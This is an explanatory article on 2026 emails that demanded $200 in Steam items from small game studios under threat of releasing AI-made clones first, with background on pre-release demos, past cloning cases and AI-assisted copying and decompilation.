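# Extortion of game developers with threats to clone their games using AI

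## How small games are shown, sold and copied before release

In extortion by threat of cloning, someone emails a small video game studio that has announced a game but not yet released it, and threatens to release an AI-made copy first unless the studio pays. Studios reported such emails in autumn 2026, with demands of about $200. The threat works only because small studios show their games in public for months or even years before anyone can buy them, which lets would-be copyists see them too.

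A clone is a game that closely imitates another game's rules, look or presentation, whether or not its maker copied any code or art. An AI clone is a clone made largely with generative AI tools. The usual method is called vibe coding, a term the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. A person describes the program they want in ordinary language, an AI model writes all or nearly all of the code, and the person asks for changes until the result is good enough.

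### Months in the shop window

The American company Valve runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. A studio puts up a "Coming Soon" page on Steam long before its game is released. According to Valve's *Coming Soon* guidelines for developers, the page needs images, a written description and ideally a trailer, and must be up for at least two weeks before a new product goes on sale. Valve recommends publishing the page as soon as the studio is ready to talk about the game, and sees no strong downside to leaving it up for a long time unless the game changes a lot in between. Players who sign up two years ahead can be just as likely to buy as those who sign up two weeks ahead.

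Players usually can't buy a game from its Steam page before release, but they can add it to their wishlist, a list of games they want to hear about. Valve allows sales before release only in rare cases, for partners it knows well and that have a proven record on Steam. Developers gauge interest by the number of people who have wishlisted their game. On release day, Steam sends those people an email or a phone notification, as Valve's *Wishlists* guide explains. Wishlists can also affect where a game appears in the shop.

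Valve says there is no minimum number of wishlists a game needs before Steam starts showing it to users, and no formula that predicts sales. How To Market Game's *Valve just radically changed the behavior of demos* warns developers not to launch with fewer than about 5,500, because the game would then miss Popular Upcoming, one of Steam's lists of games about to come out. The two claims are compatible, since Valve is talking about being shown anywhere on Steam and the article is talking about a single list. The 5,500 figure is an outsider's rule of thumb, not a published threshold, but it gives studios that believe it a strong reason to show their games publicly for a long time before release.

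Studios gain wishlists by showing people the game. They post clips of work in progress on social media, stream the game and talk to the press, and many eventually publish a demo, a free playable part of the game. The demo for the space game *Everspace 2* was downloaded 100,000 times during two of Steam's festivals, and the game gained 74,000 wishlists, over a third of its total at the time, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Everything you need to know about making and releasing a demo*. Steam featured that game prominently, so a typical small studio can expect far less.

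The festivals are now called Steam Next Fest, a week-long showcase of demos for unreleased games held in February, June and October. Valve started them in 2019 because developers complained that new games struggled to get attention and that demos drew too little feedback, according to two employees' slides for Valve's *All About Next Fest* (2025). For the edition of 22 February to 1 March 2027, Valve's *Steam Next Fest* rules require each game to have a public store page, a publicly playable demo by the time the event begins, and a release date after it ends. A game may take part only once. Anyone can therefore download part of each game before it goes on sale.

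Steam Next Fest has also become very crowded. François Courset, a consultant at the games advisory firm Naavik, puts the June 2026 edition at 4,382 demos, 66% more than a year earlier, while the total number of new followers those games attracted grew by only 22%. In *Steam Next Fest's AI Problems*, Courset (2026) blames a growing catalogue and AI tools that make games easier to produce. The top tenth of games gained about 121 followers, down from 163. Small studios without an advertising budget still have few alternatives to a public demo. "Showing games early is how indies get seen," the studio Digital Sun wrote in an October 2026 statement quoted in *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026).

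### What a trailer gives away, and what a demo does

Some games can be copied from a short video. In March 2026 the developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a prototype, a version of *Tetris* in which the whole board rotates, and strangers who had never played the prototype built playable versions. Most people know *Tetris*, she said in 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, so a viewer can watch the clip and "understand the full extent of it".

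A game like that is an extreme case. A trailer shows a game's basic rules, art style, menus and the feel of a few scenes. It does not show details such as how fast the difficulty rises or what an upgrade costs, or the levels the studio left out of the video. A copyist has to guess or invent those. For a puzzle game there may be almost nothing to guess, but a clone of a long strategy game made from the trailer would be a different game that looks similar.

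A demo gives the copyist the program itself. They can replay any part of it and measure what happens. They can also search the files for pictures, sounds and text, or try decompilation, which turns a finished program back into readable source code. How much they find depends on how the studio packed the demo, and it can include material that players never see. Valve's *Demos* guide describes demos that are "literally the same files as the full game", with a licence check that keeps players out of the rest. The instructions are written for games already on sale, but a studio in a hurry could build a pre-release demo the same way.

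Taking a demo down does not remove the files from the disks of people who already have them. When a studio deactivates a demo, Steam stops new downloads and no longer launches existing copies, but Valve warns that people may still be able to run the demo outside Steam unless it checks for a licence. This may be one reason Valve's advice on demos is more cautious than its advice on store pages. It generally recommends waiting until launch to release a demo, with exceptions such as games that people need to try before they understand them. But a studio that wants to be in Next Fest has to release a demo before launch.

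### Copying an idea, a look or a file

Developers tend to say "stolen" for several acts that copyright treats very differently. The mildest is imitating the idea of a game by rebuilding its rules with new code and art. A copyist may also imitate the look by drawing new pictures that resemble the old ones, or may copy the code and art files themselves.

*SkyFar*, a phone game by the Bangalore company Rubiq Lab, strongly resembled *Luftrausers*, an unreleased game about aerial combat by the two-man Dutch studio Vlambeer. It reached Apple's App Store in spring 2013 (on 24 March according to Engadget's *Vlambeer 'fully intends' to fight Luftrausers clone* (2013), on 10 April according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Vlambeer to fight latest cloned game release*). Rami Ismail, who ran Vlambeer's business side, told Engadget that the copyist had taken "also the visual style" and that this gave the studio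 more room to fight. Rubiq Lab replied that it had produced its own code and art, which may well be true but would not stop the game from being a clone. Apple removed *SkyFar* that year, but it was back in the store by the week after *Luftrausers* came out in March 2014, as Game Informer's *Vlambeer* (2014) reported.

Someone copied the horror game *The Backrooms 1998* and put the copy on sale. The game's developer, who goes by Steelkrill Studio, told 404 Media that he found out when a commenter accused him of re-releasing his own game. Nearly everything in the copy's files matched his, including family videotapes from his childhood that he had built into the original. He suspects that the copyist used a decompiler. His game was already on sale when it was copied, but a demo exposes its files in the same way.

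### Ninja Fishing, 2011

The best-documented case of a copy of a studio's idea reaching the market first also involves Vlambeer, and dates from two years before *SkyFar*. In 2010 the studio sold a browser game, *Radical Fishing*, to a games website and kept the right to make its own version for Apple devices. The player lowers a hook past the fish, hauls up as many as possible, and then shoots them out of the air. That December, Vlambeer and two outside collaborators began an unannounced iPhone remake called *Ridiculous Fishing*.

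In July 2011 the studio Gamenauts released a trailer for *Ninja Fishing*. As in Vlambeer's fishing game, the player lowered a line, hauled up fish and killed them at the surface, but with a sword instead of a gun. TouchArcade's *A Seafood Buffet* reported at the time that Gamenauts acknowledged the inspiration and that the uproar forced Vlambeer to reveal its remake early. Vlambeer then asked only that Gamenauts wait so that both games could come out together, according to the email printed in Pocket Gamer's *Ridiculous Fishing creator writes an open letter to Gamenauts over clone*. Gamenauts offered a credit and a share of revenue instead. Its chief executive, Stanley Adrianus, said in Joystiq's *A Ridiculous Fishing story* (2011) that commitments to investors ruled out a delay. *Ninja Fishing* came out on 4 August 2011 and reached number seven among paid apps.

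Vlambeer had planned to release its own game that September or in early October. It came out on 13 March 2013.

Most of what is known about the months in between comes from Vlambeer's interviews for *Cloned at Birth*, a long Polygon feature from April 2013. The team stopped work for weeks, restarted, and lost heart again. Jan Willem Nijman, the studio's designer, heard people praise the clone as a great original game, and expected players to accuse Vlambeer of copying once its own version appeared. The delay cannot all be blamed on Gamenauts, because Vlambeer also worked on several other games in that time, though Polygon describes one of them as mainly a way of avoiding the fishing game.

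*Ridiculous Fishing* was still a hit. It got near-perfect reviews, and Apple named it iPhone game of the year. Adrianus had argued in 2011 that originals usually do better than their clones. He said another developer had cloned his own *Burger Rush*, and the original did better because it was the better game. His argument has some merit, and *SkyFar* never found much of an audience either. But Vlambeer was not a typical victim by 2013, because its campaign against cloning had made it famous among developers. A 2012 Game Developers Conference talk on cloning had filled a room with more than 200 people. An unknown studio would have to explain which game came first to players who have no reason to care.

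Copying *Radical Fishing* took at most about a year, since the game had been public for nearly that long when the trailer for *Ninja Fishing* appeared. Before AI, copying a game much faster than that required a very small game and someone who could program. The number puzzle *Threes* took its makers 14 months and came out on 6 February 2014. By 9 March, Gabriele Cirulli, a 19-year-old Italian programmer, had published *2048*, a free browser game based on other imitations of *Threes*, after a weekend's work. Within days, a company called Ketchapp had a phone version in the App Store. The designer of *Threes*, Asher Vollmer, said he could accept imitation, but not at "the moment we plant the flag", according to Game Informer's *Threes Developer Speaks Out Against Flood Of Clones* (2014). *Threes* was at least already on sale when these copies appeared.

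### From copying to extortion

In the Vlambeer case, the copier, Gamenauts, offered money to the original developer. In the extortion scheme, the sender asks the developer for money in return for not releasing a clone first. Vlambeer had asked Gamenauts not to release first as a favour.

The harm a clone can do depends on whether it comes out before the original. Players who see the clone first may think the original is the copy, and the clone may take some of the attention the studio has spent months building. Once the original is out, the sender can still copy it but can no longer release first, so the real deadline is the studio's own release date, whatever date the sender names. Studios often list that date on their store page. Releasing early would remove the threat, but the game would be unfinished and have fewer wishlists.

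If a studio thinks a clone coming out first would cost it $20,000, a $200 payment is worthwhile on paper as long as it lowers the chance of that happening by more than one percentage point. But paying may not lower the chance at all, because the sender keeps whatever they have built, can ask for more money next month, and has no control over anyone else who downloaded the same demo. The calculation also leaves out whether the sender would carry out the threat. In 2011, a threat to spend months of skilled work over $200 would not have been credible.

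## How AI made copying a game fast and cheap, up to October 2026

By March 2026, people were making playable copies of small unreleased games in hours or days, with AI models writing the code. They mostly worked from footage, which they watched or gave to a model, and rebuilt what it showed without using the original program. Someone who has the program, for example from a published demo, can also try to recover its code. AI sped up both methods. Many of the figures for time and cost come from the copyists themselves, who tend to boast.

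### From a video to a playable copy

Before AI, someone copying a game from footage had to work out the rules, write the code, draw the art, and then play the result repeatedly to find what felt wrong. For a simple game, the steps after working out the rules took the most time. With vibe coding, the model writes the code and can make passable art, so the person mostly plays the game and tells the model what feels wrong.

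An early case came from Japan. On 26 February 2026 Kamaboko, a developer and YouTuber, posted the first video about a tower-defence game that players control by typing. On 4 March someone using the name Kamaboko Kōsatsu Kōsatsu uploaded a game with the same title to Unityroom, a Japanese website where free browser games can earn their makers a little advertising money. Kotaku reports that the uploader then posted a video admitting that AI had generated everything in the copy using Kamaboko's videos and published user manual. The manual may have helped more than the videos, since a manual describes rules that a viewer has to infer.

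Kotaku picked up the story from Automaton's *AI-generated rip-off of unfinished Japanese indie game beats original to release* (2026), but it calls the game *Typing Room* and says the copy took "two days", while Automaton calls it *Typing Magician* and says about two hours. Automaton is probably right about the title, which also appears in the web address of the copy. It is less clear which time is right, because both figures come from the uploader, who also said that making games takes "about the same skill level as working part-time at a convenience store". The copy was uploaded within six days of the first video, so it took no longer than that to make.

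Neither outlet gives much detail about how the copy played. Automaton saw "striking similarities" to the original and reports almost 30,000 hits, enough to put the copy among Unityroom's popular new releases, though some visitors may have come because of the scandal. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, as the uploader called the copy retaliation for an older game in which Kamaboko had allegedly plagiarised *Pokémon* and *Palworld*. Kamaboko had been working on the typing game for only about a month, so there wasn't yet much to copy, but the copy reached the public before the original. Some Japanese developers said they now worried about posting videos of unfinished work. Gamer Janai, whose blog post had made the case widely known, advised them to claim a store page early, so that nobody could take their title, and to keep detailed specifications private until late in development.

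Freya Holmér posted her clip of a rotating *Tetris* on 17 March. Someone replied that it could be a game by the next day, then posted a clip of their own version 4 hours and 39 minutes after her post, according to PC Gamer's *After this game dev shared her prototype online* (2026). This is the most reliable of the reported times because it is based on when public posts were made, not on the copyist's word. Charlie Greenman, who made another version called *Rotris*, told 404 Media it took him several prompts and roughly a day. Holmér saw up to four AI-made versions, one of them in mobile app stores.

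Holmér called the first copy "a bad clone", and 404 Media judged that two of the copies lacked the finesse of her animations. Her game was also unfinished. When she posted the clip, she hadn't yet decided how a player would win or lose, so the copyists had to decide that themselves or leave it out. She wrote that they "don't know how to elevate this concept beyond what they've already seen". That may well be true of people who spend an afternoon on a copy, but a more patient copyist could add ideas.

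She told PC Gamer that the copies made her feel pressed to release her own version as soon as possible, and she hurried to put together a Steam page. She later said that a new AI clone appeared every day in the first week. Then people lost interest in the clip, the clones tapered off, and she went back to working at her own pace. Greenman said "no one was interested" in his version, and it doesn't seem to have taken many players from her.

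In June, the developers of a fishing game said that AI clones had helped promote the original, according to Rowe (2026), in *Indie devs behind viral fishing game say "AI slop" clones helped promote*. Their game had already gone viral, so a little-known studio can't count on the same benefit.

*AI Is Already Generating A Flood Of Indie Game Clones* (Zwiezen, 2026) brought Holmér's story to more readers in July. The article relies on 404 Media's interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened. It also points out that the clones are often worse than the originals, but that players may not care if a clone is free or very cheap.

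People who cloned games for a living used to need much longer than *Rotris* took. A former employee of Midnight Works, a Moldovan company, told 404 Media that the company would turn a trending game into a "stripped down clone" in a few months, using generative AI "at every step", from banners to 3D models. Midnight Works did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company was making products to sell on consoles and *Rotris* was one man's variation on a prototype.

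Jeremy Morris, a professor of media studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told 404 Media that AI creates nothing new here and only "amplifies the amount that people can do". He is right that shops rewarded cheap copies long before AI, but speed matters a great deal to a studio with an unreleased game. Vlambeer's browser game had been playable for nearly a year before the trailer for a clone appeared, while Holmér had less than five hours.

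### Famous games for ten dollars

By the summer, AI models could generate simple games. In July the programmer Al Sweigart used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, to generate a batch of small games in various programming languages. He reported in *Vibe Coded Games Experiments* (2026) that some worked decently, some were rough and some failed altogether. The successes included *Tetris*, *Space Invaders* and *2048*, a puzzle that Gabriele Cirulli had programmed in a weekend in 2014. Sweigart said he wouldn't pay 99 cents for any of them.

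By August enthusiasts were sharing AI-made snowboarding, boat racing and dungeon games. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) cautioned that models at the time could really only remake existing games, because they relied on past data such as YouTube clips of old games. Making something that looked new took many rounds of expensive prompting. This limit does not protect studios from copyists, who want to remake existing games.

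Then, around the start of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model can operate other programs on a person's computer, including Blender, which artists use to make 3D objects. Within days, people were posting clips of well-known games they had remade with it. Haddick (2026) discusses several of them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse*.

| Game remade | Time or cost, according to the maker | Faults, according to Haddick |
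| --- | --- | --- |
| *Super Smash Bros.* | About $10 of computing | No proper physics or animation, one stage, missing modes |
| *Sonic the Hedgehog* | 25 or 53 minutes, depending on the model's setting | No colour, proportion or sense of speed |
| *Contra* | Not given | Hard to see what is going on, floaty jumps, heroes who seem immune to enemy fire |
| *The Simpsons: Hit and Run* | Not given | No characters, a car that moves wrongly, a blinding sun |

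Haddick clearly dislikes these AI copies, but Zaddy, the user who made and posted the *Smash Bros.* one, admitted to similar shortcomings, writing that it "isn't full game quality" and lacked online play and most of the maps. Zaddy also said that the *Mario Kart* copy and a few others had cost about $10 each to make.

The *Sonic* experiment shows better how cheap copying a game had become. The faster of the two versions used 1% of the weekly allowance on one of OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions. At that rate, one subscriber could make about a hundred games of that standard in a week. Nobody would want to play most of them, but that might not matter to someone planning to threaten many studios.

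The choice of games makes the model look more capable than it is, though. *Sonic* and *Smash Bros.* have been famous for decades, and the internet has plenty of footage and descriptions of them, much of it presumably in the model's training data. An unreleased game has no such record, so anyone copying it has to give the model whatever the studio has made public. That may be a trailer and a few pictures or, if the developer has been as open as Kamaboko, a series of progress videos and a manual.

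Studios can't easily show less of their games to the public. *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries* (Klepek, 2026) describes a viral clip as one of the last promising ways for a small game to get noticed, now that many games websites have closed or lost staff and conventional advertising feels like a waste of money.

### Starting from the program

Someone who has the program has less to guess. But games often reach players as machine code, the instructions a processor runs, without most of the names and comments that made the source code readable. Decompilation reconstructs source code from that machine code. Hobbyists decompile old console games to study them, change them or make them run on modern PCs. The strictest version is matching decompilation, in which the new source code has to produce the same machine code as the original, byte for byte, as *Can LLMs Really Do Matching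 Decompilation?* explains.

Recovering a game's code by hand took years for a game of moderate size, even with several people working on it, according to the operator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked volunteers' progress on such projects. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) calls the operator only Encounter, while GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* gives the name as Luke Street.

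AI began to change this before GPT-6 Astra. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a hobbyist who worked enormously faster on a Nintendo 64 game after switching to Claude Opus 4.5. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an enthusiast who started from scratch on a Game Boy Advance game from 2001, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The agent found a hidden joke that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. With help from two other people, the enthusiast decompiled 51% of the code, which left almost half of a small game unfinished.

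On 15 October 2026 Street announced that decomp.dev was closing. Street complained mainly about people's behaviour. Some had taken other volunteers' unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, in some cases against the volunteers' wishes. Others had rushed out barely working PC versions while the volunteers were still recovering the code. Koebler's headline was that AI had made reverse engineering "too easy". Street did write that recent models were much better at following complex directions and producing natural-looking code, and thought AI could speed up the work considerably given "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but did not describe it as able to turn any game into source code on request.

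The site decomp.dev shut its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects keep their own pages, according to Kicevski (2026) in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*.

Street also said that anyone with an AI subscription can now make a basic port, meaning a version of a game that runs on a different kind of machine, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). But Street added that a basic port doesn't let its maker add new features, and that many of the people making these ports have no idea how the code works. Because a port is still the same game, a copyist who wants to pass it off as a new one would have to change at least the title and the pictures, and anyone starting from a demo might have to invent the rest of the game.

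Ports became much more common after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. People posted versions of well-known games that ran in a web browser, and publishers responded with many takedown notices, which are formal requests to remove material that infringes copyright. In *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche* (Parker, 2026), Luke Dicken said that developers and publishers need to take this "decompile-and-port" wave seriously. He might have been expected to play down the danger, since he led AI research at the publisher Take-Two until April 2026 and now runs a consultancy on AI for games.

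Dicken also argued that the problem is "artificially enlarged", because AI companies charge less than their models cost to run. If so, the problem might shrink when prices go up, though he doesn't expect it to go away. But prices would have to rise a lot to deter anyone. At ten times the cost Zaddy reported, a rough knock-off of *Smash Bros.* would still cost only about $100.

He expects publishers to respond with more intrusive copy protection and with streaming, in which the game runs on the company's own computers, "since nobody can decompile what they can't get their hands on". Small studios are poorly placed to restrict access to their games in this way, because a demo is meant to reach as many players as possible.

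It isn't clear how much of this applies to a demo of an unreleased PC game. The projects on decomp.dev mostly covered classic games, and the people making quick ports relied on tools that skilled volunteers had already written. A new demo usually has no such community. But a copyist can take a demo's pictures and sounds without understanding its code, and AI might help do this quickly. In one of the September experiments, a user said that GPT-6 Astra needed about 15 minutes to extract a PlayStation 2 game, including its initial graphics and maps, before moving on to the characters. Copying files exactly doesn't require AI, so some of the alleged thefts may not have involved it. *Devs Behind Needle In A Haystack Clone Complain* (Parker, 2026) reports that the makers of a haystack-searching game alleged a "byte-for-byte identical" copy.

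### What a clip leaves out

A copy can alarm a developer on social media if it looks right for a minute, but a game for sale has to run on many different PCs, save the player's progress, stay interesting for hours, and be fixed when players find faults. The September remakes had hardly any of this. The *Smash Bros.* copy had one stage, and in the *Contra* copy the enemies' bullets didn't seem to do anything. A player would notice that within seconds, but a short clip might hide it.

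A game's balance is harder to copy than its appearance. A strategy game may have dozens of units, each with its own price and strength, and its makers adjust those numbers for months so that no single choice always wins. An AI model will supply plausible numbers where a trailer shows none, but somebody has to play the game to find out whether they work. Supporting the copy is also difficult, because a copyist who doesn't understand the code has to rely on the model to fix whatever players complain about, and each fix may break something else.

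In *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game*, a beginner using the free game engine Godot describes spending about 40 hours over a couple of months on a metroidvania, a type of game in which the player explores one large connected map. The result was never going to work, and the user gave up, concluding that vibe coding whole projects is "largely a myth" and that AI can build prototypes at best. One person's failure is too little evidence for that conclusion, and models have been improving so quickly that the next one may be able to complete a project that an earlier one couldn't. The same applies to Sweigart's test, which he ran two months before Opus 5.5 came out.

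People with more experience of organising work seem to do better. TechSpot published an account by the owner of a digital marketing agency who used AI agents to port classic PC games to iPhones and iPads. He compared the work to managing a "fast, capable, yet blinkered technical team", and treated his agents much as he treats his employees. Because the games already existed, nobody had to invent levels or work out prices, but he still had to direct the agents towards clearly defined goals.

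Researchers have also tried making original games this way. In *A Game in a Day*, by Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues, the AI chose what to change in the code and how, while the human designer mainly played the game and gave feedback. If copyists work like this too, playing may become the slowest part of the job. That is no obstacle for a game like the rotating *Tetris*, where a round lasts minutes. Kamaboko's game was also small, and neither was a long game with a story or many hours of levels. To check a twenty-hour game from start to finish once, a copyist has to play it for about twenty hours or trust the model to test its own work.

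## The emails demanding $200, from 30 September 2026

By late October 2026, three small studios had publicly reported extortion emails demanding $200. In at least two of the cases, the sender wanted Steam items. These are virtual goods, such as decorated weapons for a shooting game, that Steam users can trade or sell. The reports came on 30 September, 2 October and 18 October.

### Iron Pilgrim and Circusar

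Weasel Pit is making *Iron Pilgrim*, a roguelite, a type of game in which players who die start again but keep some of what they have earned. Weasel Pit wrote on X and Reddit that someone had recreated the game with AI and wanted $200 not to publish the copy on Steam. Output Lag's *Valve won’t ban AI-made games* (2026) dates the report to 30 September. According to *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求* (松本, 2026), an article on the Japanese site Game Spark, Weasel Pit also posted the email. The sender promised to cancel the release if Weasel Pit sent $200 worth of Steam items within 24 hours, and used the name Zagir Harif, which may be invented or belong to someone uninvolved.

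Weasel Pit refused to pay and assumed that the sender had made the clone from clips on social media. Neither article mentions a video, a picture or any other proof that the clone existed, although Weasel Pit wrote about it on Reddit as if it were real. Output Lag's article came out four weeks after the demand and doesn't mention anyone releasing a clone of *Iron Pilgrim*.

Some people doubted the story. The games site InTheIndie found an older Reddit comment in which Weasel Pit had told another developer that if their game came out on Steam, Weasel Pit would make and release a free version. The thread seems to have been about a game about finding the only four-leaf clover among 35,000. InTheIndie suggested that Weasel Pit had invented the extortion for publicity. Weasel Pit admitted that the comment was wrong and apologised to the other developer, but denied inventing anything and said that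 other developers had received similar emails.

The comment is embarrassing because it shows that Weasel Pit had threatened another developer with a clone, but it is weak evidence that the email was fake. Weasel Pit hadn't asked that developer for money, and plenty of people write things on Reddit that they would never do. Still, InTheIndie's suspicion wasn't absurd, since small studios badly need attention and anyone can send themselves an email under a made-up name.

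A second studio's report makes it much less likely that Weasel Pit staged the demand. On 2 October Psicodart Games, which is making the action game *Circusar*, said that it had received a similar demand, also from Zagir Harif. To stage both, Weasel Pit would have needed Psicodart's cooperation or would have had to email Psicodart under the same false name. Either is possible, but would take a lot of effort for a little publicity. Psicodart could also have read Weasel Pit's posts and invented a matching email, although nothing in the coverage suggests that it did.

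Output Lag counts the second email as another $200 demand, and 松本 describes it only as similar to the first. Neither reports its wording, its deadline or how Psicodart answered it.

### Dragon's Chronicles

The best-documented email went to Takashi Mochibe, a Japanese developer at Studio At Home. He is making *Dragon's Chronicles: Twin Stars of Reginleiv*, a tactical role-playing game in which both sides take their turns at the same time, and plans to release it on Steam in the first quarter of 2027. It is the latest in a series that players had downloaded more than 35,000 times by August 2026.

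Mochibe made the threat public on X on 18 October. The next day, Game Spark published *「200ドル相当を払わなければクローンゲームを先に公開する」* (稲川, 2026), which quotes several lines of the email in Japanese. The sender claimed to have recreated a similar game using AI tools and to be ready to release it on Steam first. Mochibe had one chance to prevent the release, by handing over $200 worth of Steam items within 24 hours. The sender said that a video was attached as proof and that there was no room for negotiation.

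There was apparently no video. Mochibe replied that if the sender had really copied his game and made a more enjoyable one, he would buy it for $200. In public he made fun of the price, writing "Isn't that pretty cheap?" in Output Lag's translation, and added that anyone who tried to copy the game would probably regret it. He thought the email was spam sent to developers at random, but still advised others to be careful.

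He was also sure that nobody could easily copy his game with AI. The game's store page discloses AI-generated material in some of its illustrations, icons and character voices, so he isn't opposed to using the technology. That gives his opinion a little more weight, although making an icon with AI reveals little about how well AI can copy a combat system.

Output Lag suspected the email was "random phishing spam". It was probably sent as spam, but "extortion" describes it better than "phishing", which usually means tricking people into giving away a password or other private information. The sender openly demanded money and threatened harm.

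### 385 times as many wishlists

On 20 October Mochibe reported that wishlists for his game were up 38,400% on the previous day, to 385 times the earlier number. Game Spark covered his report that evening in *ウィッシュリスト前日比+38,400%！AIクローンゲームで脅迫された日本のインディーSRPG開発者がむしろ宣伝になったと報告* (いわし, 2026).

The article gives no absolute numbers and does not make clear whether the percentage refers to the game's total wishlists or only to those added that day. If it refers to the total, a game with 100 wishlists one day would have had 38,500 the next. That is seven times the roughly 5,500 that some marketing advice recommends before launch, and seems far more than a few funny posts and a couple of articles would produce.

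The percentage more plausibly refers to the number of wishlists added in a day. Two on the first day would mean 770 on the second, and ten would mean 3,850. The simplest possibility is that one person added the game on the first day and 385 did on the second. Starting from one would also explain why the percentage is so round, since an increase from one to any whole number is a multiple of 100%, but Mochibe may have rounded it.

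A little-known developer would be very glad to gain 385 wishlists in a day, but that is only 7% of 5,500, so he would need about two weeks at that rate to reach the total. The percentage increase is large mostly because hardly anyone was adding the game before.

Mochibe thanked people for their kind messages, which had encouraged him. He emailed the sender again to ask for regular threats, since they were good advertising, but got no answer. He then added the extortionist to the game's credits as an honorary publicist.

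Mochibe got attention because he was funny, because he was the first Japanese developer known to have received such an email, and because two articles about him appeared within three days of his post. The tenth developer to publish the same email will probably get much less attention, so his case doesn't show that being threatened is good for a studio. The coverage gives no similar figure for *Iron Pilgrim* or *Circusar*. The episode does give other developers a reason to publish their emails instead of deleting them. It also gives dishonest developers a reason to invent one, so accusations like InTheIndie's may become harder to dismiss.

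### One sender or several

The three demands look alike, as far as the published details go.

| | *Iron Pilgrim* | *Circusar* | *Dragon's Chronicles* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studio or developer | Weasel Pit | Psicodart Games | Takashi Mochibe |
| Made public | 30 September | 2 October | 18 October |
| Demand | $200 in Steam items | $200, reportedly on similar terms | $200 in Steam items |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Not given | 24 hours |
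| Name used by the sender | Zagir Harif | Zagir Harif | Not given |
| What the sender claimed to have | An AI clone, to be released on Steam | Not given in detail | An AI clone, ready for release on Steam |
| Proof | None mentioned | None mentioned | A promised video, apparently missing |
| Developer's answer | Refused to pay | Not given | Offered to buy the clone for $200 if it was better |

The shared name suggests that one person or group wrote to both Weasel Pit and Psicodart. The link to Mochibe's email is weaker, because the coverage doesn't give the name its sender used. But the price, the deadline and the unusual choice of Steam items all match the demand to Weasel Pit, and two people are unlikely to have come up with that combination separately.

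Weasel Pit had put the email online more than two weeks before Mochibe's post, and several websites had described its terms, so anyone could have copied it and sent it to somebody else. A copycat would ask for the same sum in the same form by the same deadline, so these details don't show whether an email came from the original sender or a copycat.

The wording doesn't settle the matter either. The quoted lines of Mochibe's email are in Japanese, and it isn't clear whether the sender wrote them in Japanese or someone translated them for publication. A translation can keep the offer of a single chance and the refusal to negotiate, but it loses the spelling mistakes and odd phrases that might identify the writer.

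The text looks like a template. The quoted lines contain nothing specific to *Dragon's Chronicles*, such as a character, rule or scene, and could have gone to any studio with an unreleased game on Steam. Someone who had spent days rebuilding a tactical role-playing game would probably have mentioned some detail of it. The missing video would also fit a template if the sender promises one in every email and never attaches it. But the sender may have just forgotten the attachment, or an email service may have removed it.

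The emails the developers received may contain better evidence. An email's full header records the servers it passed through, so comparing the three headers could show whether the messages came from the same place. The sender must also name a Steam account at some point to collect the items, and finding the same account in all three emails would link them far more firmly than a matching price. None of the articles about the three cases mentions a header or an account.

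### How the story spread

The press picked up Weasel Pit's posts within about a day, and the Japanese sites weren't the first to cover them. The Polish article *Autor klona zażądał 200 dolarów za niewydawanie podróbki na Steamie*, on GRYOnline.pl, was online by 1 October. Its headline calls the sender "the author of the clone", which implies that the clone exists, but the more careful summary below it attributes the story to the developer.

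Japanese coverage began on 2 October with Furukawa (2026), *「クローンゲームを先に発売されたくなければ3万円払え」との“ゲーム開発者脅迫メール”が相次ぐ*, published by Automaton. Furukawa converted the demand into 30,000 yen and mentioned several reports from developers. The headline described the threat as probably a bluff but still pretty nasty. That was a sensible reading, since no one seems to have seen a clone by then, and Automaton published it before most English-language sites had covered the emails.

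Game Spark followed on 5 October with a longer article that covered both InTheIndie's accusation and Weasel Pit's denial. It also described the first known change of behaviour by a developer who had not reported receiving one of the emails. The developer, tomo-mana, jointly runs GREENHORN, the studio behind the card-based role-playing game *Project Solaris*, and had been posting progress updates twice a week. After the news about the emails, tomo-mana announced that the updates would become less frequent until it was certain that the game would be hard to copy even with them. That would depend on how quickly the studio could develop the game and how hard it would be for an outsider to work out what the game needs.

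This decision was bad for a studio that had launched a crowdfunding campaign in January, because people who are asked to fund an unfinished game like to see progress. Mochibe, who actually received a threat two weeks later, instead drew as much attention to his game as he could. Both were making role-playing games with fairly complicated rules, so the kind of game doesn't explain the difference. Temperament might, and tomo-mana also decided before Mochibe had shown that publicity could help.

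Mochibe's case led to a second round of articles in Japan. Game Spark covered the email on 19 October and the wishlists on 20 October. The trade site GameBusiness.jp reprinted 稲川's article a few hours after it first appeared, without reporting any new victims.

The emails received wider coverage only after a developer in the audience asked Valve about them at Steam Indie Connect, an event in South Korea, on 27 October. The developer said that small studios were getting such emails and asked whether Steam had any protection against them. Valve's Tom Giardino, who had not heard of the emails before, said extortion was mainly a matter for investigators. Outlets in several countries reported the exchange the next day, including GamesRadar+ in *Valve says devs can fight AI clones on Steam* and, in German, TweakPC in *KI-Erpressung* (2026).

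The sender told Mochibe that the clone was finished, and Weasel Pit's post also described a game that someone had already recreated. In the later question to Valve, the threat was slightly different. GamesRadar+ quotes it as "If you don't pay, we'll clone your game with AI and release it first", and TweakPC described it in the same way. This may be a different version of the email, or a loose summary by someone speaking from memory. The difference probably isn't a translation error. GamesRadar+ took the quotation from an AI-assisted translation of a Korean report, but Output Lag translated the Korean transcript separately and also has the senders threatening to copy the games.

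A developer can ask someone who claims to have a finished clone to show it, and the missing video counts against the claim. A threat to make a clone is harder to disprove because the sender doesn't need to show anything, and anyone with an AI subscription can make such a threat.

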